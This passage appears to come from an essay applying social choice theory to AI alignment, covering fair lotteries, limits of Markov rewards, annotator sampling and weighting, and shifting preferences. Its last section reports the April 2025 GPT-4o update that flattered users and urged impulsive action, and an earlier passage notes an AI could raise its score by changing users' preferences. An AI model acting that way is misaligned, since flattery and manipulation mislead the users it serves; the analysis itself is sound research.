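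Harsanyi's other reply was that, before anyone knew who they would be, Bob had the same chance as Ann of turning out to be the person who gets the ticket. Once we count this "great lottery of life", he argued, there is no reason to hold another lottery. Simon Grant and colleagues later responded that a chance of being someone else differs from a chance of getting something, and that the same axioms need not apply to both.

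A simpler difficulty is that Harsanyi's reply seems to excuse favouritism. An official who gives every permit to members of one ethnic group could say that everyone had an equal chance of being born into it. That would not satisfy the people he turned away, since no one gave them an actual chance of a permit.

A utilitarian can still support lotteries because of their effects. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, gives the example of conscription, where an unfair way of choosing recruits may damage their morale and the army's performance. Lotteries also prevent officials from favouring their friends. A sum of utilities can easily include these benefits. But the effect on morale depends on people knowing how the choice was made, and people who use an AI assistant rarely know whether its answer came from a random draw.

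### Putting the procedure into the outcome

The philosopher John Broome answers instead that the table describes the results in too little detail. Bob goes without the ticket whether he loses a fair toss or Ann gets it as a gift, but with the gift he also suffers an unfairness. If that unfairness is worth −0.2 to him, the gift totals 0.8 and the toss still totals 1. The group can then prefer the toss and still satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory.

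Broome's theory of fairness explains why Bob would have a complaint. Some reasons for giving a person something are claims, meaning that we owe it to that person in particular. Other reasons, such as doing more good overall, are not. Fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to one kidney, we could satisfy their claims equally only by giving it to neither, which would waste it. A lottery instead gives each of them a chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for satisfying the claim. He thinks other considerations can outweigh fairness, so if the stakes are high enough it can be right to choose the person who will benefit most.

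On this view, it matters what an AI system is distributing. If it allocates hospital appointments, patients have claims to them. It is much less clear that 40 people who want a one-sided answer about basic income have a claim to it, because wanting it doesn't mean anyone owes it to them. They may be entitled to some influence over the default, but that is a question of equal say rather than fair chances.

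A common worry about Broome's approach is that it makes expected utility theory empty, because no behaviour could violate the theory if we can add anything we like to the description of an outcome. A mother who tosses coins only on Tuesdays could say that a Tuesday without a coin toss is a different outcome. Similarly, if a reward can depend on the policy's own probabilities, we can make any policy maximise reward by giving it a reward of 1 and all others 0. Broome responds by distinguishing two outcomes only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out the mother's distinction, but we then have to decide that unfairness is a good reason for a preference before we can use the theory to evaluate lotteries.

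Karni raises another problem, which he credits to Broome himself. Whether Bob's loss is unfair depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, so the unfairness may not be part of the outcome. This matters because expected utility theory usually assumes that we can combine outcomes freely. We should then be able to construct an option in which "Bob loses a fair toss" is the result for both heads and tails, but a toss that Bob loses either way isn't fair.

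Karni's own solution is to give each person a utility for each procedure. He calls a complete way of allocating something, such as "toss a fair coin for it", a "social state". In his example, if a procedure gives Ann the ticket with probability p, her utility is √p and Bob's is √(1 − p). Giving Ann the ticket outright yields a total utility of 1 + 0 = 1, while a coin toss yields √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41, the highest possible total. Ann would still rather have the ticket for certain, but her first 50% chance is worth more to her than her second. This is how Karni represents a sense of fairness that people already have.

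Harsanyi's theorem still applies at the next level up, where we are unsure which procedure will be used. The group's utility is then the average of the possible procedures' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Karni illustrates the two levels with a story from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one ticket to Disney World and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She could toss a coin in another room and then announce who gets the ticket. As far as the children can tell, she has just picked one of them. With the utilities above, the hidden toss gives each child ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, for a total of 1. If she tosses the coin in front of them, the total is 1.41. The open toss is better because the children know about it, since their chances are the same either way.

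A language model that samples its answers is like the mother in the other room, because its users see one answer and usually don't know what other answers were possible or how likely they were. If Karni is right, developers who randomise for fairness also have to tell people that they are doing so. On Broome's view, the hidden toss may already satisfy Bob's claim to a chance, even if he never finds out about it.

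### Do people value fair chances?

Karni's calculation depends on the shape of the curve. If people instead dislike risk so much that a chance p of the ticket is worth only p² to them, each friend values the coin toss at 0.25. The total is then 0.5, well below the 1 from giving the ticket to Ann. Decision theorists who reject expected utility for individuals often use curves of this kind, because these curves explain why people pay to avoid gambles. So giving up independence for individuals can count against lotteries instead of supporting them.

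The developer might also care about equality between the two friends, and could account for it by adding the square roots of their values. The gift still scores 1, and the toss scores 0.5 + 0.5, which is also 1. A slightly stronger concern for equality would favour the toss. In general, a planner who respects people's own attitudes to risk will favour the lottery only if the planner dislikes inequality more than those people dislike risk, which would be true everywhere only by coincidence.

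In *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer*, Borah (2019) argues that we should look for a concern with fair chances in people's own preferences before adding one on their behalf. Suppose that Tom and Bob both need the only available kidney. Tom would rather get it himself than have Bob get it, but he would most like to keep a 90% chance and give Bob 10%. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this preference if only the final allocation matters. If Tom's utility is u when he gets the kidney and v when Bob gets it, his expected utility from giving away a chance q is (1 − q)u + qv. This is linear in q, so unless u and v are equal, he should give away all of his chance or none of it.

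There is some experimental evidence that people behave like Tom. In a probabilistic dictator game, one player receives a sum of money that she cannot share, but she can give another player any chance of getting the whole amount. Borah reports that in experiments by Krawczyk and Le Lec in 2010 and by Brock, Lange and Ozbay in 2013, a significant proportion of players gave away some chance, about 10% on average. This is evidence against the straight line, but 10% is far below the 50% that a fair toss would give. Players may feel that money handed to them is already partly theirs, or may want to seem generous at little cost. The game also doesn't test whether the loser of a fair draw accepts the result, which a developer who wants to randomise needs to know.

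Institutions' use of lotteries is weaker evidence. Borah lists lotteries for public housing, places in schools and universities, American green cards and military service. These show that people accept lotteries for some scarce goods, but perhaps because lotteries are quick and hard to manipulate.

### Letting the group value lotteries

If individuals care only about their own chances, a concern for fairness can still enter when we combine their utilities. Grant and colleagues, as Borah explains, apply a curve, such as the square root, to each person's expected utility before adding. The coin toss then scores √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41 and the gift scores 1. The scores and the preferred policy are the same as in Karni's example, but the reasons differ. Karni's square root describes Ann and Bob's preferences, so a developer could check it by asking them, whereas the one Grant and colleagues use is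 a value judgement made by whoever combines the utilities. A developer who applied both square roots would count the same concern twice.

Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed another formula in 1992. They kept expected utility theory for individuals and also kept the Pareto principle for lotteries, but replaced the group's independence axiom with two weaker conditions. Under one of them, if the group is indifferent between two options while some members prefer one and some prefer the other, it must prefer a lottery between them to either. Under the other, if the group is indifferent between two options, mixing them 75:25 is exactly as good as mixing them 25:75. Mongin and Pivato show that the resulting formula can contain each person's expected utility, its square, and the product of different people's expected utilities. A simple case for Ann and Bob is

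W = U_A + U_B + U_A × U_B.

Giving the ticket to either person scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and tossing a coin for it scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25.

One of Karni's two objections to this approach is that it leaves no room for people to care about fairness to others. Suppose that A, B and C have equal claims to a kidney. A can choose between a lottery that gives the three of them chances of 40%, 60% and 0% and one that gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. If A cares only about her own chance, as Epstein and Segal assume, she should be indifferent. Karni thinks she might well prefer the second lottery because it treats B and C more fairly. He also points out that this could be tested, since A has nothing to gain or lose.

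The group also no longer always prefers a better chance of a better result. Suppose Bob would have a slightly better view from the seat, so the ticket is worth 1.1 to him and 1 to Ann. Giving it to Bob scores 1.1 and giving it to Ann scores 1, but tossing a coin for it scores 0.5 + 0.55 + 0.275 = 1.325. The group therefore prefers a coin toss between the two results to the better result for certain. Karni considers this unreasonable if the options are complete descriptions that include the procedure. If they describe only who gets the ticket, this preference seems to be what someone who agrees with Diamond should expect.

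### After the toss, why not toss again?

The mother's coin lands heads, so Abigail wins the Disney World ticket. Benjamin objects that his mother preferred tossing a coin to simply giving Abigail the ticket, which is what she will be doing unless she tosses again. If her preferences depend only on the chances that still lie ahead, he is right, and she should toss again. Whoever loses the next toss can make the same argument, so their mother may never give either child the ticket.

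Most parents would tell Benjamin that he has had his chance. For this answer to be consistent, the value of giving Abigail the ticket has to depend on how she came to get it. Karni reports that Machina defends the mother this way. The defence means giving up the view, which many economists take for granted, that decisions should depend only on their future consequences. Karni reaches the same result by a different argument, that the mother has already chosen a fair procedure and randomising again cannot make it any fairer.

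Benjamin's argument raises a practical problem for AI assistants. Suppose an assistant gives one of two slanted answers with equal probability, and users can ask it to try again. Unless it stores the first draw, it draws again each time. A user who keeps asking until he sees the answer he wants has a 7 in 8 chance of getting it within three attempts. The policy is the same for everyone, but persistent users get better odds. A developer could prevent this by making one draw per user and storing the result, but then a user who loses the draw would keep getting the answer he didn't want.

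### Fair prospects or fair results?

All these formulas favour fair chances before the coin is tossed. But Ann and Bob still end up with very unequal results, and someone who cares about equality might object to that too. Bring back the option of a voucher worth 0.1 for each friend, and score each plan by the worse-off friend. The score is ex ante if we average over the coin toss before finding the worse-off friend, and ex post if we average afterwards:

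| | Ann expects | Bob expects | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the ticket to Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss for the ticket | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A voucher each | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The ex ante score fits Diamond's intuition, but it is the same for a toss that leaves one friend with nothing and a plan that gives each of them 0.5 for certain. The ex post score distinguishes these two, but it is no higher for the toss than for the gift, and maximizing it means choosing the vouchers against both friends' wishes.

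The two approaches can also disagree when total utility is the same. In an example that Mongin and Pivato take from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one plan gives Ann 3 and Bob 1 for certain. The other tosses a coin and gives the winner 4 and the loser nothing. The toss gives each an expected utility of 2, so it is fairer ex ante, but the certain plan always leaves a smaller gap between them. Adler and Sanchirico prefer the ex post approach and advise policymakers to focus on how equal outcomes are likely to be rather than on whether people have equal prospects.

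One compromise is to average the two scores, giving the ex ante score a weight of λ and the ex post score a weight of 1 − λ. The gift then scores 0, the toss 0.5λ and the vouchers 0.1. The toss wins if λ is 0.5, but the vouchers win if λ is 0.1, again against the wishes of both friends. For any λ above zero, the toss also beats the gift, even though neither result of the toss is better than the gift. The average therefore breaks statewise dominance, and it can also break the Pareto principle for lotteries. The economist Marc Fleurbaey noticed that compromises of this kind can have the drawbacks of both approaches. He proposed keeping statewise dominance but respecting unanimous preferences only when nobody faces risk or everyone faces the same risk. His rule still rates the toss and the gift equally, as Mongin and Pivato point out, so it does not answer Diamond's objection.

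How much the conflict matters for an AI system depends on how often the system makes the same decision about the same people. If an assistant chooses between two styles of answer at random, with even odds, someone who uses it every day for a year will get close to half of each, so a fair chance gives her nearly a fair share. If the system decides once who gets a kidney, the loser has no later draws to compensate. The argument for randomising is probably easiest to accept in the first case, but taking turns might work just as well there.

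### What a reward function can express

Some of these objectives cannot be written as an ordinary reward. In reinforcement learning, a system acts over a series of steps, gets a reward at each step and learns a policy with the highest expected total, usually counting later rewards for less. The reward is normally Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current situation and action, not on earlier events. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no such reward can capture.

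One of their examples has the same structure as taking turns. Suppose a system has one ticket to allocate on Friday and another on Saturday, and we want each friend to get one. Let F_A and F_B be the rewards for choosing Ann or Bob on Friday, and S_A and S_B the rewards for Saturday. Both ways of taking turns should have the highest possible total, M, so

F_A + S_B = M and F_B + S_A = M.

Adding these equations shows that the four rewards sum to 2M. Giving Ann both tickets earns F_A + S_A and giving Bob both earns F_B + S_B, so these two totals also sum to 2M. Since neither can exceed M, both must equal M. Any reward that makes taking turns optimal therefore makes giving either friend both tickets equally good.

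Not every such failure is serious. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that in another of the counterexamples, the two policies differ only in a situation that the system never reaches. But failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and tested whether any reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no such reward, and the proportion of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

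We can fix the problem with taking turns by including Friday's winner in the description of Saturday's situation, so that the reward can depend on who won. This is not enough for the coin toss, because the record of who has which ticket is the same whether Ann won her ticket in the toss or received it as a gift. The record would also have to include the toss, which brings back Broome's idea of a fuller description. Abel and colleagues consider only policies without randomness, so their theorem does not directly cover lotteries.

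Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, do allow random policies. They consider rules that rank policies by the expected totals of several reward functions, which here could represent different people. They prove that if a single Markovian reward can reproduce such a ranking, so can a weighted sum of the separate rewards. They describe this as a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning, which needs a new proof because a system can produce only some of the lotteries Harsanyi considered. A single Markovian reward cannot rank policies by the lowest expected total among the people, unless the same person always has the lowest.

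The theorem is about reproducing a whole ranking. A developer may only want the right policy to rank first, and Skalse and Abate show that this is always possible for a fixed policy without randomness. But a reward can make a coin toss between two gifts optimal only if it makes giving either gift outright optimal too, so training might produce any of the three.

Skalse and Abate also discuss what they call modal tasks, in which we judge a system partly by what it could have done. Their example is an instruction that the system should always be able to return to where it started. They prove that Markovian rewards usually cannot express such tasks either. Diamond's complaint is similar in that Bob cares whether he could have won.

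These results don't rule out including fair chances in a single objective. The formulas of Grant, Epstein and Segal all give each policy one number, but they score the policy as a whole, whereas an ordinary reward scores each response. Skalse and Abate sketch a training method for a wide class of objectives of this type. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, including those that take turns. All of these approaches depend on keeping a separate score for each person or group. A reward model fitted to everyone's ratings together, without recording who gave them, lacks the information the developer would need.

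## Deciding whose preferences count: fixed individuals, crowds and users

Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems both assume a list of people, each with a complete set of preferences that doesn't change during the calculation. A small committee comes close to this. AI developers usually have messier data, from paid annotators who compare sample answers, an anonymous crowd whose identities nobody has checked, or users who click a thumbs-up. The theorems hold for any list of people, even a badly chosen one, but their conclusions extend to the people the system affects only if the data represent them.

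### Who has standing

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, borrows the legal term "standing" for the right to have one's views included. He argues that designers have to decide who has standing before a social choice process begins. Even if people vote on who may vote, someone has to decide who takes part in that vote. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

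One of his examples is a self-driving car that can go faster to save its occupants time or slower to save energy. He cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. If the car learns its default speed from its occupants, the preferences of other people who live with the pollution don't count. User ratings of a chatbot also leave out other people its answers affect, such as the owner of a restaurant when a user asks for a scathing review of it.

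The Pareto principle therefore protects people less than it seems to, because it covers only those whose preferences the objective counts. If only the occupants count and they all want to go faster, an objective can satisfy the principle and give no weight to the rest of the town.

Some exclusions are harder to avoid. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Parents might speak for their children, but Baum notes that younger people hold different views on some subjects, such as acceptance of gay and transgender people. Future generations can't answer a survey at all, and they may vastly outnumber us. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives could speak for small children and animals. Harsanyi's formula would still apply, but the representatives would have to guess some of the utilities.

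Seth Baum concludes that designers who use social choice still have to make ethical decisions, and he thinks this strengthens the case for giving an AI a particular ethical view directly. Baum and Slavkovik (2025; a different Baum) agree in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views only moves the moral choices, often to places where they are harder to see. That seems right, but it is a weak reason to program in an ethical view instead. A designer who does that also has to decide whose welfare the view covers, as Seth Baum acknowledges, and decides without consulting anyone else.

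### Sampling annotators

A developer can rarely ask everyone in the population it has chosen. A simple random sample gives each member the same chance of selection, so everyone has equal expected influence before the draw, though most people have none afterwards. Whether the sample still represents them depends on its size and how the developer recruited it.

Suppose that a group makes up 5% of a large population and the developer picks 50 people at random. Each pick misses the group with probability 0.95, so the chance of missing it every time is

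0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077, or about 7.7%.

If a group makes up 5% of the population, ten randomly chosen annotators will include none of its members about 60% of the time. It takes a sample of 90 to bring that chance below 1%. The relevant sample size for any question is the number of people who judged it, which is often far smaller than the number in the whole dataset.

Sampling can also reverse a majority. In the version of the basic income example without answer C, 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. If 50 random people vote, there is about a 6% chance that more of them choose B. A larger sample reduces this risk but does not correct biased recruitment. If all the annotators come from one website for paid tasks, adding more only gives a more precise estimate of what that website's workforce prefers. One remedy is to recruit set numbers from each group, as organisers of citizens' assemblies often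 do, but this guarantees places only for the groups that the developer thought of.

Two public datasets approach the problem differently. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. It includes samples that match the census for Britain and the United States, and it links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. It covers unusually many countries, but an average of 20 people per country is too few to represent most of them. Participants also had their own conversations, so probably few of them judged the same answers.

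In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected preferences from fewer countries but had more people judge the same answers. Their dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. For more than 2,500 questions, at least ten people judged the same set of answers. Most social choice rules need this overlap because they combine different people's preferences about the same options. In 44% of cases, the annotators also explained their choice, which may help researchers tell whether an annotator disliked an answer's politics or its style.

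Even with good overlap, a developer has to extrapolate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a preference model must generalise to new answers and questions, and from sampled annotators to a wider population. Tianyi Qiu's *Representative Social Choice* (2024) makes this generalisation part of the theory. It treats the data as a random sample of person-issue pairs and studies how well a decision based on the sample will serve the whole population. Representation then becomes a statistical learning problem, in which a rule may fit the sample but fail elsewhere.

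A standard bound from learning theory shows what such a guarantee looks like. Suppose that a developer tests M policies on n independent pairs and records how often the person approves of the policy's answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's approval rate in the sample is within

√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

of its true rate. With 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one policy chosen in advance. If the developer instead tests 1,000 policies and picks the winner, the margin grows to 7.3 points, because the winner may partly have been lucky. The number of policies matters less than one might fear, since it enters only through a logarithm.

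So sampling leaves much of social choice theory intact. Averages from a random sample approach those of the population as the sample grows, and we can calculate the error. Arrow's problem also remains. If the population's majority preferences form a cycle, a perfectly representative sample will contain the same cycle, and Qiu proves impossibility results like Arrow's for this setting.

### Choosing whom to ask next

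Random sampling collects, on average, as many judgments from people whose judgments are easy to predict as from people whose judgments are hard to predict. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who uses a language model to guess how each person would judge each pair of answers, and who can replace only some of the guesses with real judgments. Each person's score is 1 minus the average squared error in the data about them. The developer combines the scores in a welfare function and collects the judgment that would increase its value most.

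The value of asking person i another question is roughly

(expected reduction in i's error) × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + 0.5)^(ρ − 1),

where Uᵢ is the person's current score, wᵢ is a weight the developer chooses and ρ controls how much extra priority goes to people with low scores. If ρ is 1, only the size of the improvement and the weight matter. In the unequal setting that Ding and colleagues test, ρ is −5. An equal improvement then counts just over four times as much for someone with a score of 0.6 as for someone with a score of 0.9.

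They also prove that maximising the average score can leave a group below an acceptable minimum even when the budget could meet every group's minimum. Their training experiments used synthetic personas instead of people. Using the personas' actual answers for 20% of the comparisons recovered 75–86% of the gap in predictive performance between a policy trained only on guessed answers and one trained only on actual answers. It is not yet known how well this works with humans, who may contradict themselves or not reply.

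There is also a difficulty in finding the people whom the model misunderstands. The method estimates errors by comparing the first model's guesses with those of other models. If all of them are 95% sure that someone prefers answer A, the estimated squared error is

0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² ≈ 0.048.

If she always prefers B, the true error is 0.95² ≈ 0.90, about 19 times as large. The method is unlikely to query her, because the models' predictions agree. Ding and colleagues prove that their algorithm exactly maximises the estimated welfare function, but the proof does not require the estimates to be accurate.

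Their welfare function also measures how well the data represent people rather than how well the system serves them. A developer might know exactly what all 40 supporters of answer B want and still give them A every time.

### Heavy users and multiple accounts

A product's users choose whether to give feedback, and some give much more than others. Suppose 10% of users supply 60% of the ratings. Each of them then supplies 0.6/0.1 = 6 times the average number, while each of the others supplies 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 times the average. If every rating counts equally, each heavy user therefore counts about 13.5 times as much as another user.

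These are weights of the kind that Harsanyi's theorem left open, except that nobody has chosen them. They can easily change the result. In the example of 100 people, suppose that the ten heaviest raters all belong to the 40 who prefer answer B, and that the developer adds up utilities in proportion to the number of ratings:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 60 | 40 | 70 |
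| People count by ratings given | 26.7 | 73.3 | 70 |

The balanced answer loses to one that 60 people like least. No one has lied or changed their mind.

If the developer knows who gave each rating, it can scale down the heavy users' ratings so that everyone who took part has the same total weight. This adds noise, since one person's careless click may count as much as dozens of ratings from somebody else. It also doesn't help people who never rate anything. The developer can give extra weight to participants who resemble them in age or country, but has to assume that people who rate answers want the same things as similar people who don't.

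Unequal weights can be defensible when someone chooses them for a good reason. Conitzer and colleagues mention giving more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to people who have influenced one another and so aren't independent sources. It is much harder to defend giving some people more weight because they have more time to submit feedback.

With an anonymous crowd, the developer can't even scale the ratings properly. In the version of the example without C, A wins a vote by 60 to 40. If 21 of B's supporters each open a second account, B wins by 61 to 60. Conitzer and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts. Social choice theorists call a rule anonymous if swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result. Yet to treat people equally in that sense, a developer has to know enough about them to tell that two accounts belong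 to different people.

An open crowd can be unrepresentative even without fake accounts. Baum gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter. Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so in effect only those users' preferences counted, and they soon taught it to be obscene.

### When people join and leave

For a fixed group, maximising total utility is the same as maximising average utility, because the total is the average times the number of people. The two can differ once the system's behaviour affects who is in the group.

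Suppose the assistant always gives answer A, and the 40 of its 100 users who dislike A stop using the product. The remaining 60 have an average utility of 1 and a total utility of 60. If the assistant always gives C instead, all 100 stay, with an average of 0.7 and a total of 70. A developer who maximises average utility among current users will therefore choose A and lose the 40 who dislike it, while one who maximises their total utility will choose C.

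The total isn't a reliable guide either, because it counts each person who leaves as a zero. With a fixed group, the zero on the utility scale was arbitrary and didn't affect the comparison. Here it stands for how well people do without the product. If the 40 find another assistant that is worth 0.5 to them, A's total is 60 + 40 × 0.5 = 80, which beats C. If the best they can find is worth 0.1, A's total is 64 and C wins. The two are equal when the alternative is worth 0.25. A developer can't learn what the alternative is worth from its users' ratings, because the people who left no longer give any.

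For most products, the best solution is probably to fix the list of people in advance, for instance everyone who used the assistant at the start of the year, and to count them whether or not they stay. Harsanyi's theorem then applies again. This doesn't work for decisions that affect who will ever exist. Adding one person with a utility of 0.6 to 100 people with 0.7 raises the total but lowers the average, and philosophers have found serious problems with maximising either. Maximising the total can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and maximising the average can count against creating someone who would have a good life. Choosing an assistant's default style will rarely raise this question, but using an AI to help set population or climate policy might.

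Someone could also deliberately change whose preferences count. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines someone who kills everyone with rival values, so that an AI designed to follow the values of all living people adopts the killer's. Less drastically, a company could count only its allies' preferences. The objective alone gives no grounds for calling either act wrong, since it measures only what the people currently included want. Baum therefore argues that designers need a separate standard for judging how that group was formed.

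### Incomplete preferences and missing answers

Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems both assume that everyone can compare any two options, but people sometimes can't. Asked whether a dying relative should hear a frank prognosis or a comforting one, someone may find neither better. Recording this as a tie would be a mistake, because a slightly better-written version of the frank answer would break a tie, and for many people it wouldn't settle the matter. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a single utility function can't represent such preferences. A developer can still apply part of the Pareto principle by following the comparisons that everyone can make and agrees on. But that leaves many pairs of options unranked, and a system that has to answer needs another way to choose.

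More often, data is incomplete because nobody showed people the answer they would have preferred. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, two of the answers expressed opposite ends of a scale from research on global values, either traditional versus secular values or economic and physical security versus self-expression.

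People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. The comparison is a little uneven, since people chose from a menu that included both extremes while the models generated their default responses. Another language model classified the answers, and it was 80–91% accurate on examples whose category was known.

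The practical problem doesn't depend much on the exact percentage. Developers usually generate the answers for comparison by running a model several times. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four answers made this way included a traditional answer. Someone who wanted a religious response to news of a bereavement would usually have to choose between secular ones. Her choice between them would not reveal that she preferred a religious answer, and neither would the choices of more people like her.

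The researchers addressed this by asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", which raised the figure for traditional answers to 60%. Models also learned people's differing preferences better from comparisons of these answers than from answers sampled separately from 21 models. Community Alignment uses this method. Still, the developer decides what kind of diversity to look for, and the two scales from global values research don't cover every way people disagree about a chatbot.

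### What kind of preference a rating expresses

So far, a person's rating has stood for what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three things that it might be:

- Welfare preferences concern outcomes that affect the person's own welfare, and leave out her concern for others.
- All-things-considered preferences are about what would be best overall, including for moral and social reasons.
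- Elicited preferences are whatever a particular method of asking produces.

They give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Counting these answers equally is a reasonable way to learn how to please users in the short term, but not to decide whether such a model should exist. The question didn't mention the writers who own the copyright, and many of the same users might object if they thought about them.

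Arrow's theorem applies to rankings of any kind, whether they express tastes or moral convictions. Harsanyi's mathematics is almost as flexible, since it requires only that preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms. But his weighted sum measures how well people's lives go only if it is built from welfare preferences. All-things-considered preferences can count the same interest more than once. Suppose Ann and Bob each value a ticket at 1, and three other people judge that Ann should have it, each by a margin of 0.5, although it makes no difference to their own lives. The totals are 2.5 for Ann and 1 for Bob, so Ann gets the ticket because of the other three people's judgments, even though she and Bob value it equally.

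Neither theorem is directly about elicited preferences. A developer can use a rating as evidence of welfare or of a moral judgment, but has to argue that it is good evidence.

Annotators' ratings often don't measure their own preferences. Developers may ask them which response is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like to receive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the results "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, and say that they can be many steps removed from anyone's welfare. Counting these judgments equally may also be unfair. If most annotators don't notice an antisemitic trope, the trope will be rated harmless.

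The case for equal weights is therefore stronger for welfare than for judgments of harm. When judging harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people it would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it. When people seriously disagree, the developer might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. That would protect small groups, but it would also give a veto to anyone willing to exaggerate their objections.

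The kind of preference also determines what disagreement means. When annotators disagree about whether a historical claim is true, some of them are wrong, and combining many independent opinions can cancel out their errors. There may be no errors to cancel when they disagree about which tone they like. Halpern and colleagues note that standard training treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth, which fits questions of fact much better than questions of taste.

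### Do people give the same answer twice?

Some disagreement in the data is noise, because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues asked the same participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating the scenarios in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers around 10–18% of the time. They did so more often when they found a decision difficult or took longer to make it.

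Random changes of mind are less damaging than they may appear. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A, and that everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 15% of the time. The share who choose A in a survey will then be

0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57%.

The majority looks smaller but remains a majority. The result can reverse when one side switches more often than the other. If 60% of people prefer A, and A's supporters switch 30% of the time while B's switch only 5%, A gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44% and loses. Asking each person several times would reveal this, but few developers would want to pay for repeated answers.

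It is unclear whether to treat a person's most frequent answer as her true preference, correcting the rest as mistakes. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether such "true" values correspond to anything real, and warn that someone could use such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. A person who wavers over who should receive a kidney may be accurately reporting that the case is close. Kidney allocation also differs greatly from choosing a chatbot's tone, so the exact percentages may not apply there.

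### Preferences that the system changes

When people change their minds over months rather than weeks, they do so for better reasons, such as learning something, reflecting, or taking up a new way of life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI could handle some of these changes by aiming at what a person would want if she were better informed. That doesn't settle what the AI should do when her values change without her learning anything, or when she adapts to an oppressive or addictive environment. The AI can also raise its own score by causing such changes itself.

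Suppose hearing answer A every day gradually wins over the 40 of our 100 people who preferred B, until everybody values A at 1. Always giving A scores 60 by the preferences people started with, less than the 70 for the balanced answer C, but it scores 100 by the preferences they end up with. Under Harsanyi's theorem, we add up utilities, but the theorem doesn't specify whether to use those from before or after the change. If the developer keeps collecting ratings and retraining, the later utilities will count by default.

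If the system kept the original preferences forever, it would ignore everything people learn. It could instead count each person's past, present and future preferences as if they belonged to different people, but that would require another set of weights. We need to know whether the 40 changed their minds because A's arguments are good or because they never heard any others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that nobody has found an obvious way to distinguish these cases. Baum points out that ethics teaching also changes people's values and is usually a good thing, so the aim can't be to avoid all influence.

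### User ratings as a training signal: GPT-4o in April 2025

Several of these problems occurred at once when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

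OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w relative to the main signal, the flattering answer wins when

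0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.6w,

which is true for any w above about 0.67. Below that, the system is candid. A modest change in one weight can reverse its behaviour even though no user has changed their ratings.

OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody was testing for flattery. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

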